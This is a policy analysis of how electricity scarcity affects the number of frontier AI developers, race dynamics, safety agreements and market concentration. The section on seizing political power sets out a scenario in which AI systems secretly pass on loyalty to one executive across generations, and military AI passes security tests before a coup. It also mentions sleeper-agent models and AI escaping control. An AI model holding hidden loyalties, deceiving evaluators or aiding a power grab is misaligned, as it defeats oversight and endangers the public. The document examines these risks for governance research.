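Open-weight developers also need less power to reach users, because anyone with suitable chips can run their models. Much of the serving load falls on other companies' data centers, so an open-weight developer can have many users without contracting for a gigawatt itself. OpenAI, by contrast, has to find electricity for everyone who uses its models through its own service.

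Whether these followers belong to the frontier depends on how strictly one reads "near the highest capability." A business choosing a coding assistant may not care about a four-month gap, especially if the open model is cheaper. If a gap that size still counts as near, the frontier includes more developers than the five with the most compute, and power scarcity has reduced their number less than one would expect from the capacity figures.

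A stricter definition would include only developers that reach new capabilities first. Power matters more to this smaller group because being first has usually required some of the largest training runs. Followers may also find it harder to keep up. If the leaders' computing keeps growing fivefold a year and a follower's only doubles, the gap widens 2.5-fold each year, and the follower must make up the whole difference with better methods to stay four months behind.

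## Whether fewer developers make safety oversight easier

Few developers are known to have stayed out of frontier AI solely because they lacked power, but that could change as sites grow. If it does, the world would arguably be safer. Inspectors would have fewer organizations to visit, and the sites would be too large to hide. A handful of companies could agree on safety rules more easily than dozens could. A developer with few rivals, or with rivals far behind, would feel less pressure to skip safety work in order to finish first.

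Fewer organizations would make inspection easier, but wouldn't reduce the work in proportion. To know what a developer is training, an inspector has to check every site the developer uses, and a company like Google uses many. If the developer rents, the inspector may also need the cooperation of a landlord and a chip owner.

### What power adds to compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the computers it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, lists four properties that make this practical. Large-scale computing is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable because someone can physically keep a user away from a chip, which is much harder with data or algorithms. It is quantifiable, and a few companies control key steps in making the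 chips. These properties help governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence who gets to do so.

The need for power helps oversight mainly by making sites easier to detect. A gigawatt site needs cooling equipment, a substation and often its own power plant, and developers file much of the paperwork before the chips arrive. Regulators can learn about a site early from its air permit or, in Texas, from the ownership details that developers in the grid queue must disclose.

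A site's power use is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to computing capacity because some chips do far more computation per megawatt than others. An inspector also has to find out which chips the site uses.

Cutting off electricity is a poor way to exclude a particular developer. It stops the work of every tenant at the site, and a developer with its own power plant may not need a utility. Power does even less to concentrate supply, because electricity can come from many more sources than advanced chips can. A government that wants to influence who trains frontier models would do better to control chips and use power records to locate those chips.

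### What satellite images miss

Epoch AI's database is a rough test of how much outsiders can see without legal powers. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Coverage was about 26% in March 2026, and by November 6 Epoch AI estimated it at 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%.

Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centers, so much of the capacity missing from its data may be in older or smaller ones that it hasn't tried to find, rather than in hidden ones. But many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing capacity, and they matter more if developers can train one model across several of them.

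Outsiders can also misread the sites they find. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, so the largest future sites should be easier to spot.

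It is harder to tell who is using a site. In its mid-2026 table, Epoch AI projected that the QTS Cedar Rapids site would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, more than any other site at that date, but listed no user. It listed three users for Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic) without saying how much each uses. Users can also change without any visible sign, as when Anthropic leased Colossus 1.

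Satellite images don't show what a data center is computing, so they can't reveal whether a company is keeping to a limit on training. Anyone enforcing such a limit would need contracts, computer logs or people inside the company. Enforcement would be cheaper with fewer developers, but a government could demand the same access from twenty developers if it hired more inspectors.

### A race between few or many teams

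The argument about competitive pressure rests mainly on mathematical models. In the best known, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward other teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

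Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for letting the leader win, so the rival would cut safety. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to:

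leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity = 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

To win, the rival would now have to lower its safety level to 0.2, but losing is worth just as much to it (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The leader therefore wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader were ahead by 0.5 or more, it could choose complete safety.

More teams make a large lead less likely. The average gap between the top two teams is µ ÷ (n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to an enmity of 0.5. Cutting corners helps a team a lot at µ = 1, but capability matters much more at µ = 4.

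| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster in most cases. It lowers the chance slightly when capability matters most and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

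In this model, a team's capability is set at random, so more electricity or money can't improve it. The teams also choose their safety level once and can't make agreements. Later models relax some of these assumptions.

### Resources, agreements and hidden progress

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. In a small market, firms expect to gain from building powerful AI, and extra resources can make it safer. In a large market, they expect to lose but race anyway, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out.

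A power shortage could therefore make AI more or less safe. It might reduce the number of developers, which lowers the risk in this model. But it would also leave each of them with less computing, and if only a few remained, they might cut back on safety. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities, but a power shortage provides no such support.

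Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes it possible to compare having fewer labs with having an agreement. Each lab in the model decides how much of its computing to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster research endangers everyone, but the lab counts only its own share of the added danger and improves its odds of winning the market. It accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least:

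hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the value of a head start (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (60% with two labs and 50% with three). The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Under a rule that binds every lab, it falls to r, because no lab's position changes relative to the others.

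The table shows what this means for the "takeoff period", the time from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
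| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from five labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, while a common rule for three labs lowers it by 69. These figures are illustrative and assume that three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If that chance were 25% instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. In the 75% case, at least, losing a few developers to a power shortage would reduce the risk much less than an agreement among the existing ones.

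Gan also describes a solution that doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every lab immediately published what it learned about improving capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

Even two developers may race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If G is the yearly growth in both firms' profits when they race, they earn more by slowing to the pace of safety only if:

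yearly hazard from racing ≥ (1 − g) × G

Suppose racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The firms would then prefer to slow down together only if the hazard were at least 5% a year. They count only their own lost profits, so society might want them to slow down at a much lower hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown when the hazard is low. At intermediate hazard levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

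In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about one another. This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the teams in the model choose only once, so learning about rivals can show a team that one is close but can't help it respond to later moves. Frontier developers compete for years and can adjust to what their rivals do, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency fits them better.

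### What developers agreed to in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

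On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories other than Nvidia are the five developers with the most computing capacity. The accord is good evidence that a small group can reach an agreement quickly.

However, they did not agree to slow down. As Gan describes it, the accord calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. If audits led labs to spend more on safety, Gan's model suggests they would also race faster. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%.

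Promises by individual companies have also proved weak. In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from its pledge to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October prospectus to mean that Anthropic is keeping its commitment to embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) but leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop self-improving AI.

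OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, but that didn't commit anyone else to stop. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a company that acts alone, arguing that competitors should slow down too if its commitment is credible. Anthropic's retreat will make the next such commitment harder to believe.

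The largest developers had serious safety incidents in 2026, so a small number of developers with large budgets does not guarantee careful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

A binding rule could remove that disadvantage, but it would have to cover more than the accord's signatories, which are all American companies. Some of the developers close behind them are Chinese. An agreement among a few leading companies can also look like a cartel. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring on possible antitrust concerns about the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards, even though those standards would cover safety rather than speed.

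### Few rivals, closely matched

A few evenly matched developers may race harder than many unequal ones. When teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the top two affects safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.05 ahead of its only rival chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.4 ahead of the best of nine rivals chooses 0.8, which means a 20% chance, and this would be the same without the eight weakest rivals.

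Scarce power is more likely to remove weak competitors than to widen the gaps between the strongest ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had almost equal computing power at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since added Colossus 1. If a power shortage kept newcomers out while the leaders continued to rent capacity from one another, the remaining developers could be few and closely matched.

A developer that falls behind may also become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices earned a player more right away and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if that player won or tied. Players took more risks when they were behind. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe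 would hurt everyone. A real developer may therefore have even less reason to be careful, because its caution can't protect it from a rival's mistake.

Rivals that are far behind may be less of a problem. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper on races between states, a country that is behind and not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true if the countries are only moderately hostile to each other.

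In these models, a single developer with no close rival has the least reason to rush. With N = 1, Gan's formula gives the same hurdle as the common rule, so a lone lab would move as slowly as labs under that rule. This assumes the lab judges the danger correctly, and no competitor would be able to test its claims.

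## Whether concentration creates dangers of its own

A developer with no close rival could take its time, but nobody else would have AI good enough to check its work or resist its demands. Even a small group of developers could charge too much, avoid outside scrutiny and leave many users dependent on the same few systems.

### Seizing political power

Taking over a country normally requires many people. Soldiers and officials have to follow orders and workers have to keep the economy running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could replace these people if it surpassed top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society.

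A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys one person. The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret:

1. The chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems.
2. Those systems make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the chief executive.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next.
4. The military buys robots and drones that the company's AI designed, and they behave well in security tests.
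5. The chief executive orders them to seize power.

A small group with sole access to the best AI could also hack the military's systems or build its own weapons in secret. The table shows which routes depend on the number of developers, based on Forethought's reasoning.

| Route to power | How much several equally capable developers would help |
|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys one leader | Little, since a head of state could demand obedience from every supplier |
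| Secret loyalty | A lot, since rivals have the skill to find it and the military can buy from several companies |
| Hacking military systems | A lot, since the attacker needs a large lead in hacking |
| Building weapons in secret | A lot, since the builder needs far better AI than anyone else has |
| Dismantling checks on power by political means | Somewhat, since opponents could use similar AI |

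Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with one developer than with several, but still serious with several. Even if a military bought equally from five suppliers and only one was secretly disloyal, that supplier's fifth of the systems might be enough for a coup. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the military from intervening.

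The evidence is mostly theoretical. Researchers have built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals, but in April 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. The plan's first step, self-improving AI, is closer to reality. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that such AI is the core of the company's business plan.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration must also explain why courts, auditors and other checks would fail. Forethought answers that AI could replace or outwit the people who run those checks. That is plausible for a developer with a long lead, but less so while rivals have similar systems.

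*PowerBench* (2026), which tests how far AI models help users who seek power, reports that developers' policies prohibit helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. These policies restrain customers more than executives, because executives can rewrite them.

Even when there are several developers, control within each can be very concentrated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that an entity owned by the company's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This arrangement protects Anthropic from a takeover by its investors, but leaves a few people with great influence over its AI.

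A shortage of electricity would increase the risk of a coup most if it left only one leading developer, which it has not come close to doing. Going from ten developers to nine would increase the risk much less than going from two to one.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A developer without its own data centers often has to rent from a company that sells competing models. Anthropic calls Amazon, Google and Microsoft "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

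Sales through the three companies' cloud services brought Anthropic about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. That was 48% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including these three, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when they were at most $120 million. The cloud companies therefore kept up to about 36% of the sales they handled. They can also see Anthropic's pricing and could promote their own models over Anthropic's.

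Owning part of a customer gives a supplier only a weak incentive to treat that customer well. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra dollar for computing, it would lose about 9 cents through its stake and come out about 91 cents ahead.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it little formal control. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the stake is capped at 12% and carries no votes or board seat. Alphabet, Google's parent, has an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares. The contracts bind Anthropic more tightly than the shareholdings do. Anthropic can leave its ten-year agreement with Amazon early only if Amazon materially breaches it.

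Amazon also depends on Anthropic. It built its New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, and its investments in the company were worth about $74 billion on paper in April, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also rents from several other suppliers, including its rival SpaceXAI. A newcomer that rented from only one supplier, and was less important to it, would be in a much weaker position.

Falling prices are the best evidence that AI developers don't yet have much power over their customers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all struggled to stay ahead for long. In August, open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, but Anthropic received nearly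 two-thirds of the spending, so many customers still pay more for its models.

Computing has become more expensive over part of the same period, as CoreWeave's price increases show. The cause may be scarcity rather than an abuse of market power. Either way, developers face rising costs while the prices they charge are falling, and a newcomer has less revenue to absorb the difference.

In 2024, the European Commission identified partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers as a possible source of market power, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026). In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that such partnerships could make switching harder and expose developers' sensitive information. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its ties to the cloud companies had attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract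 more.

### Who can check a frontier model

Outside researchers often can't afford to repeat a frontier developer's work. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) warns that rising costs are shutting universities and small organizations out of frontier research. A university with 1,000 H100 chips would need about 100 times as long as xAI to train a model like Grok 4, even if it used its chips as efficiently.

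Money also draws researchers away from universities. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of people who earned AI doctorates in 2023 went into industry. Researchers who stay may depend on free computing from the companies they study. Marciniak warns that such support can steer research toward topics that suit the provider.

Most safety tests don't require training a new frontier model. A benchmark such as *PowerBench* needs only a finished model to question, and researchers can study the internals of open-weight models that are a few months behind the best. Access to the leading closed models is the greater problem, and more electricity for universities would not solve it. A company can restrict testing through its terms of service and suspend researchers' accounts. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty would also want the model's parameters, training data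 and training code.

Large companies may also influence the officials who oversee them. Marciniak notes that a few data-center customers can be large enough to shape a region's grid plans and still be free to build elsewhere. A small government may hesitate to impose strict rules on a company that could move a gigawatt project to a neighboring jurisdiction.

The record is mixed. A company can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and still have little influence over a hostile government. Ohio's utility commission rejected the tariff settlement that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supported. Anthropic has warned investors of political backlash over its safety views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also had to send senior staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control.

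### When many users depend on the same system

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs, according to a 2025 estimate cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A fault in one of these services could therefore disrupt many companies at once.

Using models from two developers reduces this risk only if the models don't share a weak point. Suppose each model is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. If all the failures come from a data center they share, both are down 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. Marciniak makes the same point about models that share a cloud provider or a type of chip.

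Very large sites add a physical risk. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would be about a fifth of Anthropic's capacity if the company has the 5 to 6 GW that forecasters expected by the end of 2026. A fire, attack or grid failure there would hurt the company much more than losing a small site. Large sites can afford better protection, but the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE showed that such protection has limits.

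A political dispute can also cut off a supplier. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, after a clash over military use of Anthropic's models, the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other systems and promised not to depend on one provider again. The department could switch because other capable developers existed. Even with alternatives and a strong motive, it may not have moved all of its work months later.

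*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that sends each question to the most suitable of thousands of models. That would make users less dependent on any one model, but the routing software could become a shared point of failure. Several of the authors work for Martian, a company that develops such software.

Investors share some of these risks. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earned less than expected, share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would never arrive. One developer's trouble could then reduce the money available to build data centers for the others.

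### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which Western countries combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. It compares how one project and several would affect racing, concentration of power and security.

| Issue | Case for one project | Case for several |
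|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | No outside Western rival to beat | Regulation can slow them, and rivals can compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Combined computing could give the US a longer lead | A merger could prompt China to speed up |
| Concentration of power | A good design could include checks and balances | Rivals can expose abuses and offer alternatives |
| Security | More resources and fewer systems to defend | A less tempting target, and governments can help protect each project |

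Merging the projects would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project could still compete. Separate companies also have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research, and sell safer products if customers can recognize them.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A longer lead would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment. Together, the five developers with the most computing power had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025, so combining their chips would be worth about nine months of growth at recent rates. Bureaucracy and less innovation could offset some of that gain. China might also merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan. And a government that created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

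A single project would concentrate power in three ways. It would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, leaving everyone else with weaker tools. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the two would be less able to check each other. A government could let several companies adapt and resell the project's models, and could ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought considers these rules less reliable than competition, because a very powerful project could abandon them.

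A single merged AI project would have fewer systems to secure and probably more government help, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it were large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker groups from stealing models than to stop China from doing so.

Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident about a merger's overall effect. It tentatively guesses that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. It considers good rules, under either arrangement, more important than which arrangement governments choose.

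That guess depends on regulation being able to slow several Western companies, and the voluntary pledges of 2026 offer little evidence so far that it can. The chip shortage in China also makes China less likely to match an American merger, although Chinese open models remain close to the frontier. Both points make a single project look somewhat better than it did in 2024.

Forethought also rejects the idea that a merger is inevitable. Training may become so expensive, or need so much energy, that fewer projects survive, but that doesn't mean only one will. If total revenue is R and each project costs C, the number that can cover their costs is:

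number of projects ≤ R ÷ C

Two developers can survive if total revenue is at least twice the cost of one project. This estimate assumes that competition doesn't reduce total revenue or raise costs, so it is too optimistic if developers compete on quality as John Sutton described. Antitrust law still discourages a monopoly, and a government can work with private companies without merging them.

### The argument for one project

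Supporters of a single project worry that each extra developer is another chance for a fatal mistake. Suppose each of n projects has an independent chance p of building an AI that escapes control:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, the chance is 10% with one project and 41% with five. Merging the five would increase this risk only if the single project were more than four times as dangerous as each of the five had been.

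The projects aren't really independent, because they use similar methods and make similar mistakes. If they would all succeed or fail together, five projects would be no more dangerous than one. Without competitors to notice its errors, a lone project could also be more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument is still a good reason to take merging seriously, especially for anyone who thinks the danger from each project is high. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain why they worry more about human misuse of power.

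Some supporters also expect a merger to slow AI progress considerably. Forethought counts bureaucracy and lost innovation as disadvantages in a race with China, but people who want more time for safety research may welcome the slowdown.

A project shared among governments might avoid giving one country so much control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this option but describes itself as work in progress. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the choice of owner would matter because, if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Several governments could restrain one another, but only if no member could take control of the computers or copy the AI and leave.

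### Remedies and their costs

A government that doesn't want to merge developers or leave them alone could try to limit the harm that concentration does.

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on access to power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to models and computing | Weaker incentives to invest, and wider access to dangerous AI | Shares existing capacity but adds none |
| Separating data centers from AI developers | Loses the savings from running both together | Changes who controls power but adds none |
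| Public computing | About $3.8 billion to build and equip 100 MW | Needs its own power supply |

Equal access could apply to AI models. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap use of models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals older models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. At recent rates, computing power alone grows tenfold in about 17 months. Effective compute also counts better methods, so the older models would lag by less than that. Rivals would stay closer to the leader, but more companies would hold powerful models that thieves could steal.

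A similar rule could require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to rent computing to outside developers on the same terms their own developers get. A regulator would have to work out what Google effectively charges itself. Equal terms also might not help a start-up much if every customer had to prepay as much as Nebius's newest customers do.

Separation would go further by barring companies that own data centers from developing models, so no data center owner would have its own model to favor. But Google DeepMind would become another large tenant bidding for scarce capacity, and Google would lose the benefits of designing its chips, buildings and models together. Ownership is also only part of the problem. As Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic shows, a company can hold shares without control and still have a customer locked into a ten-year contract.

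Public computing would do more for researchers. With recent Nvidia chips, 100 MW of IT power would provide computing capacity equivalent to about 121,000 H100s, slightly more than xAI used to train Grok 4. Universities could then repeat work close to the 2025 frontier and test developers' claims, though they would soon fall behind again without regular spending on new chips. They would also need access to the leading closed models, which a public data center can't provide by itself.

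Taxes and permits affect electricity use more directly. Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers. For Epoch AI's model 1 GW site, the tax would cost about $370 million a year, or 4% of total costs, which is too little to change who can compete. Bornstein and Bedi prefer a system in which efficient AI companies can sell unused permits to others.

How a government allocates permits to use electricity affects newcomers. One common method gives each company permits for a fraction of its past use. A company that used 1,000 units might get 900 permits, while a newcomer would get none and have to buy them from its rivals. Basing permits on an efficiency standard would avoid this, but a newcomer would still need a substation and a place in the grid queue.

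A regulator could help newcomers get power by reserving some new grid capacity for data centers that rent to outside developers on equal terms. In central Ohio, it could set aside 1 GW of the 8.7 GW that the new transmission line should allow around the end of 2031. Some companies already in the queue would then wait longer, and newcomers would still need money for chips.
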